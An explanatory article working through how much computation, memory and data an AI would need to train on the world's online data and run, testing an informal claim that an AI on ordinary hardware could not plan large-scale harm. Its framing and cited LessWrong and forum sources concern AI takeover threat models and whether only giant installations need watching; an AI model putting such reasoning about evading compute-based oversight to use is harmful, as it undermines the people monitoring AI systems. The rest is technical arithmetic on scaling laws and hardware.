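# How much computing power an AI would need to model the world's data and plan large-scale harm, and why estimates for general intelligence disagree

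## The claim about gigahertz, and the units an estimate needs

An AI program's computing requirements are the amount of arithmetic needed to produce it and the speed and memory a computer needs to run it. Engineers can measure these for existing programs, but for programs nobody has built, researchers have to reason from something else, such as the human brain, the history of evolution or the computing power that earlier AI systems needed. These estimates are usually for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and the published figures differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

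Forecasters use these estimates to guess when AGI might arrive, and lawmakers use them to decide which machines to regulate. Some people also use them to dismiss the subject. One such argument is that an AI would need hundreds of gigahertz, perhaps far more, just to make sense of the data available online. Because an ordinary computer runs at three or four gigahertz, the argument goes, an AI on ordinary hardware could not model the world well enough to plan large-scale harm. Anyone worried about such harm would therefore need to watch only a few giant installations.

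The gigahertz figure is an informal claim with no known source, and no paper or report appears to derive it. The only fair test is to take it as stated and work out what it implies. The intuition behind it has some merit, because the world is large, modelling it must take some computing power, and small machines can't do everything. Several people have written down versions of that intuition with other numbers and shown their steps.

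### Written versions of the argument

The closest matches to the claim are two comments in Katja Grace's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), a thread on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. Grace was collecting ideas for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The comments share whole sentences, so one person probably wrote both, and they should not count as independent opinions.

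One commenter wrote that most estimates put the brain's computing power around 10 petaflops (10^16 arithmetic operations per second), so an AI would need about as much. It would also need storage for its knowledge, and the commenter considered tens of terabytes a sensible minimum because an accurate model of a few dozen water molecules already fills gigabytes. In 2014 only a handful of computers reached 10 petaflops. The commenter expected a typical desktop computer to reach about one teraflop (10^12 operations per second) a decade later, and concluded that the AI would probably run only on a supercomputer.

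The commenter acknowledged that nobody knows how efficiently the brain uses its hardware, which is the weak point of the estimate. In a later report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a tenth of the commenter's figure would be enough. The water example is even weaker, because a person can know enough about water to plan a dam without accurately simulating its molecules.

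In the other comment, which is about the size of the internet, the commenter calculates that an AI downloading one gigabyte per second would take 2,200 years to download the data that passed over mobile phones in 2007 alone, or roughly 70 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). But this figure measures traffic, so it includes every phone call and counts a file again each time someone sends it. The distinct, informative material an AI could learn from is far smaller, and its size has not stopped developers from collecting it. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* points out that the common language models have already trained on much of the data available online. In any case, the download time depends on the speed of the network connection, so a processor's speed in gigahertz would not change it.

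In other versions of the claim, the machine is possible but unaffordable or far off. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, describes and disagrees with people who expect AGI never to happen, or never to matter much, because running it on chips would take impossibly large amounts of computing power and electricity. An older forum essay, *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, raises the possibility that hardware progress stalls and leaves the necessary computing power out of reach for generations. *AI timelines on the precipice* argues that human-level AI would not run on commercial machines until roughly 2077, because ordinary hardware is about four orders of magnitude behind the top supercomputers.

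Berglas (2008) drew the opposite conclusion from a gap of about that size. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, he reasoned that desktop computers could by then understand speech almost as well as people, and that the brain must devote well over 0.01% of its volume to that task, so a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would at least match a brain. He took this to mean that computers were already nearly powerful enough, and proposed limiting their production. Whether a gap of ten thousand times is reassuring or alarming therefore depends on what computers could do once they closed it and how soon one expects that to happen.

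### Four quantities in one number

The claim uses a single figure, "hundreds of gigahertz", for at least four quantities that have different units. This is a problem whatever the size of the number.

A modern AI program mostly multiplies and adds numbers with fractional parts, which computers store in a format called floating point. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOPs measure an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance. A machine's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s, and is comparable to kilometres per hour.

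- Learning takes a total amount of computation. Today's AI programs are neural networks, large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and developers set those numbers by running the network over huge amounts of data and correcting it little by little. This is training. Developers pay for it once per model, in FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute.
- Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes a certain number of FLOP every time someone uses it. If the answers have to arrive at a certain pace, the machine needs a certain speed in FLOP/s.
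- The parameters have to sit somewhere while the model runs. That is a matter of memory, in bytes, and a very fast machine with too little of it is no help.
- Finally there is time. A slow machine can do any finite amount of arithmetic if its owner waits long enough, so a statement that a computer "cannot" do a calculation nearly always means that it cannot finish by some date.

The time a job takes, in seconds, is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP/s the machine sustains. "Making sense of online data" sounds like training a model, and planning sounds like running one, so even a good estimate of the computation needed for one would not tell us how much the other needs.

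FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, partly because people write "flops" for both. FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, while FLOP/s measures speed. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If a brain runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, it would take ten million seconds to do that much arithmetic, or about four months. A typical mistake is to compare the two figures directly and conclude that the training run used ten million times the computing power of a brain.

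A proper estimate gives both the total computation needed to train an AI, in FLOP, and the speed needed to run it, in FLOP/s. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses figures from a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a human-level AI would take about 10^30 FLOP to train and then about 10^14 FLOP/s to run. A computer just fast enough to run that AI would need 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years, to train it. The AI therefore "fits on" such a computer only if the question is about running it, not training it.

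### What a clock counts

Gigahertz measure how fast a processor's clock runs, not how much computing the processor does in total or per second. The clock is a circuit that sends out regular pulses to keep the other parts in step, and one gigahertz is a billion of these cycles per second. *Your Computer Is Bored by You* (2014), a light piece from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, treats each cycle as a unit of thinking, which would make gigahertz a reasonable measure of a mind if it were right. On its account, each cycle executes one instruction, the basic building block of a computer "thought", so a 3 GHz processor has a thought every third of a nanosecond.

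The claim fails first because the amount of work done in a cycle varies from one processor to another. The IBM PC of the early 1980s had a clock roughly 4.7 times as fast as the Apple II's. But loading a number into the processor took two cycles on the Apple and at least four on the IBM, so for that instruction the IBM was at best about 2.4 times as fast. Steve Jobs demonstrated the same point on stage at a trade fair in 2001. An Apple computer with an 867 MHz processor finished a task in 45 seconds, while a Pentium 4 with twice the clock speed, 1.7 GHz, took 82. Jobs was selling the Apple and presumably chose the task with care, but one task is enough to show that a faster clock doesn't always mean a faster computer. Engineers call the belief that clock speed equals performance the megahertz myth.

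Clock speeds have risen only a little since about 2005, when Intel's fastest desktop chips were approaching 4 GHz and could hardly get rid of their own heat. IBM sold a 5.5 GHz mainframe processor in 2012, but that was exceptional. Around 2000, press articles had predicted processors of 10 to 20 GHz within a few decades. In *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, a LessWrong post, a self-described novice in machine learning guesses that no production processor will have a base clock above 50 GHz even in 2062. The guess carries no special authority, but twenty years of nearly flat clock speeds support it. Nobody makes a processor that runs at hundreds of gigahertz, so the claim that an AI would need "hundreds of gigahertz" can only refer to a sum over many processors.

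Computers have since grown more powerful by doing more calculations at once. Chip makers put several processors, or cores, on one chip and designed each core to work on several numbers in the same cycle. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally built to draw computer games, took this much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel. They suit neural networks very well because a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time.

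### Clock speed and the speed of thought

People also misread clock speeds in a way that tends to alarm them. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, typically fire between 1 and 100 times per second, while a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second. Some people infer that an AI must think millions of times faster than a person. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) answers them by following a calculation through Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a 1.41 GHz clock.

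A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. To produce each token, the model passes numbers through perhaps 100 layers. Each layer involves at least two matrix multiplications (large batches of multiplications and additions on grids of numbers), and each matrix multiplication needs the result of the one before, so the chip has to perform about 200 steps in order. Each step takes far more than one clock cycle. The table gives Erdil's figures, converted between cycles and time at 1.41 GHz.

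| Event on an A100 | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the nearest small memory (L1 cache) | about 20 nanoseconds | about 30 |
| Access to the next memory (L2 cache) | 140–250 nanoseconds | 200–350 |
| The quickest matrix multiplication of any size | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication that makes good use of the chip | about 100 microseconds | about 140,000 |
| One token, at 200 such multiplications in a row | about 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

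The result is about 50 tokens per second, which Erdil notes is close to the speed at which people read. If a token is the nearest thing a language model has to a thought, WGBH's count is off by a factor of tens of millions. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, so its total output is much higher than 50 tokens per second, but this doesn't speed up any single chain of reasoning.

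Erdil also says there is "no meaningful sense" in which present models think faster than people, which seems too strong. A commenter on Erdil's post equates 50 tokens per second with about 20 words per second, while a quick typist manages perhaps one, so the model is a bit more than one order of magnitude faster. The same commenter estimates that computers multiply long numbers at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people. The speedup depends almost entirely on the task, and the ratio of clock speed to firing rate predicts neither figure.

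An engineer who works on AI chips objected that the 20 milliseconds reflect today's hardware, not a law of nature. The engineer said that a network of 175 billion parameters would run a million or more times faster than a brain if every connection had its own multiplying circuit, all working at once. The engineer estimated that this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, the successor to the A100. Another participant replied that a single chip with 10^15 multiplying units would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would prevent a signal from crossing it much more than 300,000 times per second. The engineer proposed spreading the work over thousands of smaller chips with optical links between them. They did not settle the matter. Delays shorter than Erdil's are clearly possible with much more silicon, and his 50 tokens per second should be read as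 a figure for one generation of chips in ordinary use.

The comparison with the brain is also flawed because the brain has no gigahertz figure to compare. As a poster observed in *How fast is the human brain?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, the brain is highly parallel and has no internal clock to keep its parts in step.

### The conversion

Turning summed gigahertz into FLOP/s takes one multiplication:

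peak FLOP/s = number of units × cycles per second × FLOP per unit per cycle

"Hundreds of gigahertz" most naturally suggests a machine like one with a hundred 3 GHz processor cores, whose clock speeds sum to 300 GHz. In a single instruction, a modern core can multiply each of eight 32-bit numbers by another number and add a third, which takes 16 floating-point operations (FLOP). A core with two circuits for this does 32 FLOP per cycle, so a hundred cores reach 100 × 3×10^9 × 32, or about 10^13 FLOP/s.

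(Multiply-and-add is a regular source of errors by a factor of two. Hardware engineers often count the pair as one operation, a "multiply-accumulate". In FLOP it is always two.)

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 16,384 arithmetic units running at about 2.5 GHz, for a total of some 41,000 GHz. Each unit does one multiply-and-add (2 FLOP) per cycle, so the card reaches about 8×10^13 FLOP/s, in agreement with the 8.3×10^13 that Byrnes quotes for it. The card has more than 130 times the total gigahertz of the 300 GHz machine but does arithmetic only about eight times as fast, because each processor core does 32 FLOP per cycle, compared with 2 for each of the card's units. Adding up clock speeds is therefore a poor way to compare their computing power.

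In 2006 Intel launched an experimental processor, the Teraflops Research Chip, with 80 cores and a top clock speed of 5.67 GHz. Its clock speeds add up to about 450 GHz, half as much again as the hundred modern cores, but Intel designed it to sustain 10^12 FLOP/s, a tenth of what those cores can reach. If hundreds of gigahertz were enough to make sense of the world's data, this chip could have done it twenty years ago. By contrast, the chip engineer's figures for the H100 imply about 564,000 operations per cycle at 1.755 GHz, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, although its clock is slower than a cheap laptop's.

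The 2014 commenter on the brain gave 10 teraflops, or 10^13 FLOP/s, as the figure for an AI a thousand times more efficient than a brain. The 300 GHz machine converts to the same figure. The commenter expected a typical desktop to reach a tenth of that a decade later. The RTX 4090, which went on sale within that decade, delivers eight times the 10 teraflops. Most desktops contain no such card, so the forecast for a typical machine may not have been far wrong. But the commenter concluded "only a supercomputer" from where 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s could be found at the time, and shops now sell hardware that reaches the lower end of that range.

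All these speeds are peaks, and real programs fall short of them. In a reply to Byrnes, one reader pointed out that the RTX 4090 gets near its peak only on dense matrix multiplication, where almost all the numbers are nonzero. A network in which most connections are missing, as they are in the brain, would use much of the card's capacity to multiply by zero. Moving numbers around also takes time, which FLOP/s leave out. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* tries to account for this in the brain by using traversed edges per second, the number of connections in a network that carry a signal each second. Adding up the speeds of separate computers can also be badly misleading. The 2014 commenter was right that a thousand machines joined by ordinary internet links can't replace a supercomputer with the same total speed on any problem whose parts have to keep exchanging results.

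At its peak of 10^13 FLOP/s, a 300 GHz machine would take 10^10 seconds, a little over 300 years, to train GPT-3, which needs about 10^23 FLOP. Erdil estimated that running a leading model of early 2024 takes between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP per token, so the same machine could do the arithmetic for 10 to 100 tokens per second, provided that its memory can hold the model and deliver the parameters fast enough. The gigahertz claim is therefore roughly right about this machine if "making sense of online data" means learning from the data afresh, but wrong if the machine can use a model that someone else has already trained.

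## The cost of learning from the world's online data

The computing power needed to learn from "the world's data" depends first on which data is included. The phrase can mean everything that machines create and transmit, the web pages a search engine can find, or the text worth training on. All the data created in 2025 is more than three billion times the amount of text used to train Llama 3, a well-documented language model Meta released in 2024.

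### Three sizes of "the world's data"

The largest figures come from the market research firm IDC, which counts all the data that people and machines create, capture, copy and consume in a year (IDC, 2025). *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a presentation by IDC's chief executive (Larini, 2026), puts the rate at 6.9 petabytes (6.9 million gigabytes) per second in 2025 and forecasts 17.1 petabytes per second for 2029. The 2025 rate adds up to about 218 zettabytes over the year (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Larini adds that only a tenth of this data is original content. A low share helped him promote the product he was launching, which was meant to separate useful information from the rest, but IDC's count does include copies.

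Much less data travels over the internet. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that fixed broadband carried 7.3 zettabytes in 2025 and mobile broadband 1.5, a total of 8.8 zettabytes. Hardly any of this can be writing. ITU (2026) now puts the number of people online in 2025 at 6.1 billion, so the average was about 1.4 terabytes per person. Someone who typed 40 words a minute for eight hours every day of the year would produce about 35 megabytes of text, roughly one forty-thousandth of that average.

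The most useful estimate of how much text the web itself holds comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines can reach. They estimated that it holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each input, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The page count is the least certain input. The method behind it implies that Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, which the researchers find counterintuitive.

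They estimate that the whole web holds about 3,100 trillion tokens. The difference is mostly posts on closed platforms such as Facebook and messages in apps such as WhatsApp. Training on those would seriously violate people's privacy, and no single company holds them all.

A lot of web text is also junk. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of the web's deduplicated text without making the model much worse. But developers can train on good text several times, which is about as useful as having three to five times as much of it. The two adjustments nearly cancel and leave an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens (4×10^14). *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives the same number as the limit on high-quality human text, but that is right only if repeated text counts. The distinct good text would be more like 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

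Developers have so far used only part of this data. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models and Meta about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These are among the largest published figures, but the developers of the strongest models mostly don't disclose theirs.

### The 2,200-year download

The 2014 commenter who said that downloading one year's mobile phone data would take 2,200 years named no source, but the figure very probably derives from Hilbert and López's *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They calculated that humanity sent 65 exabytes through two-way telecommunication in one year. USC's press release, *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), described this as technology "such as cell phones", and the commenter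 seems to have taken the total to be mobile phone data alone. The arithmetic also fits, since downloading 65 exabytes at one gigabyte per second would take 2,060 years in decimal units and 2,210 years in binary ones, where a gigabyte is 2^30 bytes and an exabyte 2^60.

The figure covers all two-way channels. It understates the raw traffic because Hilbert and López counted bytes after the best possible compression. They also put one-way broadcasting, such as television, at 1.9 zettabytes, about thirty times the two-way figure. Using the broadcast figure would make the task look harder.

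Traffic is the wrong measure of how hard it is to learn from the internet. The world's mobile networks carried 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Ericsson Mobility Report November 2026* (2026), so they carry 65 exabytes in about nine days. A single operator of internet exchanges handled 79 exabytes in 2025, according to DE-CIX's *Global data traffic volume hits record-breaking 79 exabytes at Internet Exchanges* (2026). By that measure, learning from the internet would have become more than a hundred times harder since 2007, but many companies were training large language models on the web by 2024, which nobody did in 2007.

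The table gives download times at one gigabyte per second for several bodies of data.

| Body of data | Size | Time at 1 GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| All data created, captured or copied in 2025 (Larini) | 218 zettabytes | 6.9 million years |
| Broadband traffic in 2025 (ITU) | 8.8 zettabytes | 279,000 years |
| Two-way telecommunication in 2007 (Hilbert and López) | 65 exabytes | 2,060 years |
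| Indexed web, including page code (Villalobos and colleagues) | 18–35 petabytes | 7–13 months |
| Indexed web, plain text only (Villalobos and colleagues) | 1.75 petabytes | 20 days |
| Training text of Llama 3 | about 60 terabytes | 17 hours |

Someone who collects the web from scratch has to download the page code along with the text, which would take 7 to 13 months over a single connection, or a tenth of that over ten. Most developers can avoid this by using Common Crawl, an open collection of more than 250 billion web pages.

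Most traffic can be excluded from the estimate because it is video, and much of that is the same video sent repeatedly. According to Ericsson's *mobile traffic update*, video made up around 75% of mobile data at the end of 2025.

An AI may need video to understand the physical world, but the stock of distinct video is much smaller than the traffic suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion, together a little over three times the text of the indexed web. The conversion is rough because it depends on how finely one divides a picture into tokens.

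The connection could also keep up with new material. The same researchers estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, including private messages. That is 23 to 63 megabytes per second, a small fraction of the commenter's gigabyte per second. The computation needed to learn from the text is a much bigger obstacle.

### What a network keeps of its training text

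During training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the token that actually follows more probable, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the parameters reflect whatever regularities help with prediction, including spelling, grammar, facts such as the Loire being in France, and the way an argument about interest rates usually continues.

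Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable program can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A language model's loss, the standard measure of its error, is the average of this quantity over a text, usually with a different base for the logarithm. A model with a lower loss could therefore compress the same text into a smaller file.

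The parameters are also a lossy summary of the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text, it is about 300 times smaller than that text and can't contain most of it word for word. It keeps general patterns and passages that appear in many places, but loses most details that appear only once. For example, it may explain proportional representation well but get the result of a village election wrong.

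The 2014 comment's estimate of at least tens of terabytes for an AI's knowledge would be reasonable for a system that kept copies of its sources, but a language model needs far less storage.

### Where the 6 comes from

For a network of this type, the training compute is approximately

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP the computer performs per parameter for each token. To make the prediction, it multiplies the parameter by a number from the layer below and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. To correct the network, it goes back through the layers from last to first. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to correct the layer below, and how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which it needs to adjust them. Each of these two calculations also takes one multiplication and one addition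 per parameter, so the correction takes 4 FLOP, bringing the total to 6.

The rule works well where developers have published the numbers. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15×10^23 FLOP. The round figure of 10^23 was therefore somewhat low, and the 300 GHz machine would need about 1,000 years for GPT-3 instead of 300 years.

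Anyone who applies the rule should watch for a few things:

- Tokens here means tokens processed. A developer who goes over the same text four times pays for it four times.
- Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only those parameters count. DeepSeek's V3 model (2024) has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so someone who put in the full number would overestimate its cost by a factor of 18.
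- The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the passage. This is minor for short passages but grows with their length.
- It covers learning from existing text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. The model has to generate its attempts first, and that costs extra.

### How much text for how large a model

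A developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best balance between model size and amount of text, researchers train many models of different sizes, measure the loss of each and fit curves, called scaling laws, to the results.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential set of scaling laws in 2020. They found that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and computing budgets grow, with each tenfold increase cutting it by roughly the same proportion. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this pattern, as it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

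Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer in 2022. They described the loss with the formula

loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the part of language that no model could predict. The term with A is the penalty for having too small a model, and the term with B is the penalty for having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The two exponents are fairly close, at around 0.3. When they are equal, the most compute-efficient way to reduce the loss is to increase parameters and tokens at the same rate, each in proportion to the square root of the compute. At the sizes Hoffmann's group studied, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. The group tested this ratio with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed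 DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about as much compute in training.

This makes the cost of training rise quickly with model size. Boaz Barak pointed out soon afterwards, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, that a model 100 times larger also needs about 100 times as much text, so it costs 10,000 times as much to train. He also claimed that developers had nearly used up the available text, when they were training on hundreds of billions of words. Two years later, Llama 3 was trained on about 12 trillion words. The supply is finite, as Barak said, but the limit was much further away than he claimed.

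For models that many people will use, developers have since moved away from Hoffmann's ratio, which gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the compute needed to run it. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes, so running it uses more compute than training did once it has processed three times as many tokens as it learned from. OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 45 trillion tokens a year. That is three times Llama 3's training text, so at that rate a model trained on the same amount of text would reach this point in about a year. Training a smaller model on more text than Hoffmann's ratio suggests therefore saves compute overall, because each later use takes less.

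Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining. They calculate that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 exceeds Hoffmann's ratio of 20 to 1 nearly 100 times over, and the 70-billion-parameter version about 10 times. They consider a factor of 5 reasonable for leading models. No new universal ratio has replaced Hoffmann's. The right ratio depends on how heavily people will use the model and how much good text the developer has.

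### A worked example

Take a model with 10^11 parameters that trains on 1.5×10^13 tokens, as many as Llama 3 did:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^24 FLOP

The model gets 150 tokens per parameter, 7.5 times Hoffmann's ratio of 20. At Hoffmann's ratio, the same amount of computation would have trained a model with about 270 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens.

The 300 GHz machine, at its peak of 10^13 FLOP/s, would take 9×10^11 seconds for this, or a little over 28,000 years, assuming it has enough memory. A single modern AI accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, can sustain about 4×10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what Meta reported for the chips that trained Llama 3.1, and would take about 700 years. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would sustain 4×10^19 FLOP/s and finish in 225,000 seconds, or 2.6 days. Hilbert and López estimated that all the world's general-purpose computers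 in 2007 could together perform 6.4×10^18 instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the cluster is probably several times faster than all of those computers combined.

A real run of this size would take somewhat longer because chips fail and have to wait for each other. The next table covers other training runs on the same two machines.

| Training run | FLOP | 300 GHz machine | 100,000 accelerators |
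|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15×10^23 | 1,000 years | 2 hours |
| The worked example | 9×10^24 | 28,000 years | 2.6 days |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | 120,000 years | 11 days |
| GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra (2023), as cited by Villalobos and colleagues | about 5×10^25 | 160,000 years | 2 weeks |
| Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | about 5×10^26 | 1.6 million years | 5 months |
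| The whole effective stock of public text | about 5×10^28 | 160 million years | 40 years |

The worked example is modest by current standards. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took more than fifty times as much computation to train if Epoch AI's estimate is right, and some models released since then probably took even more. Companies rarely publish these totals, so outsiders infer them from the number of chips a company owns and how long it seems to have used them. These estimates can easily be off by a factor of two or three.

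The last row is for a model trained on all 400 trillion tokens of the effective stock at Hoffmann's ratio. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach that point between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. With fivefold overtraining, they would run out of text about a year sooner, at around 6×10^27 FLOP, because a smaller model needs less computation to train on the same text. Developers may then train on text written by models. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but evidence elsewhere was mixed in 2024, and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* warns that such text lacks the variety of human language.

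The 300 GHz machine also couldn't keep up with new text. It could train the example model on about 17 tokens per second, while people upload 6 to 16 million. Most of that text is private or not worth learning from, but even a thousandth of it would be several hundred times more than the machine could process.

### Paying once, and looking things up

The 9×10^24 FLOP of training only has to be done once, so the 28,000 years apply only to someone who trains the model on a small machine instead of copying the finished 200-gigabyte file. A model also doesn't have to memorise everything it may need. In a method called retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages to use in its answer. In 2022 Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind gave a model, RETRO, access to a database of 2 trillion tokens. RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3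 on a standard collection of test texts, with 25 times fewer parameters.

Storing such a database costs much less than training. The plain text of the whole indexed web, at 1.75 petabytes, would fit on fewer than a hundred large hard drives, and an AI that can use an ordinary search engine doesn't need its own copy. Retrieval also helps with events after training, since adding a document to an index takes far less computation than training a model on it.

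Retrieval reduces the number of facts a model must memorise, but it moves part of the computation from training to running, because each retrieved passage adds tokens that the model has to process when it answers. The model must also have already learned enough to find the right document and interpret it. A manual on bridge design is of little use to a model that can't work through the mathematics.

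## The cost of running a trained model

To run a trained model, a machine must do the arithmetic for each token and hold the parameters in memory. A rule of thumb covers each:

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

memory in bytes = parameters × bytes per parameter

The 2 is what remains of the 6 in the training rule when there is no correction to make.

Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network selects them anew for each token, so all the parameters have to stay in memory, even though the amount of arithmetic depends on the active ones.

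One example is Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run it. It has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them per token, which takes 6.4×10^10 FLOP. GPT-3 has less than a fifth as many parameters but needs more than five times as much arithmetic because it uses all of them for every token.

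Like the training rule, the rule for arithmetic leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. The rule for memory leaves out the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. With long texts, this cache can take up more memory than the parameters do.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. A trained model can run on less precise numbers, so people who run one often round its parameters to 8 bits (one byte) or 4 bits (half a byte). Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so to represent the parameters more accurately, the software divides them into small groups and stores a separate scaling factor for each. With the scaling factors included, 4-bit models need about 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice.

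Rounding the weights of Llama 3.1's largest version from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the model from 810 GB to 203 GB with a small loss of quality, according to CodeSOTA's hardware guide *RTX 5090* (2026). Rounding to even fewer bits tends to reduce quality noticeably.

### Why memory sets the speed

It is tempting to divide a chip's FLOP/s by the FLOP per token and call the result its speed. For a single user this is usually far too optimistic. A chip's fast internal memory is much too small for a large model, so the chip has to read every active parameter from its main memory again for each new token, and it does only two operations with each. The real ceiling is usually

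tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second.

The forum post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, running on 20 Nvidia H100 chips. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.2% of the time.

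Comparing Nvidia's H200 and H100 chips roughly tests this, because they do arithmetic at the same speed but the H200 has faster and larger memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its memory bandwidth is only 43% higher, at 4.8 terabytes per second compared with 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The rest of the gain probably comes from the larger memory, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

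Serving many users at once is the main way around the limit. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token, rather than reading it again for each user. A model can also use each read for many tokens when it processes a long prompt, because all of the prompt's tokens are available from the start. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. With 8,000-token prompts, the rack can serve about 870 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with about 130 with 25,000-token prompts.

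Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small, fast model to predict the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model therefore reads its parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. Epoch AI estimates that this makes generation about three times as fast when memory is the bottleneck.

Operators can also spread a model over more chips, which then read their shares of the parameters in parallel, but the chips have to exchange results, which adds delays. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated the best trade-offs between speed and cost under all these limits. According to Epoch AI's summary, if a model uses all its parameters for every token, quadrupling its size halves its speed, and doubling its speed requires eight times the memory bandwidth.

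### Twenty billion parameters at home

In this example, a model with 20 billion parameters, each stored at 4 bits, runs on a home computer with an RTX 5090, the gaming card that succeeded the RTX 4090. The model uses all of its parameters for every token. The card has 32 GB of memory and reads from it at 1,792 GB per second, according to the hardware listing site TensorFeed.

The parameters take up 20×10^9 × 0.54 bytes, or 10.8 GB. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GB for software overhead, for a total of about 20 GB. This would fit even on the older 4090, which has 24 GB.

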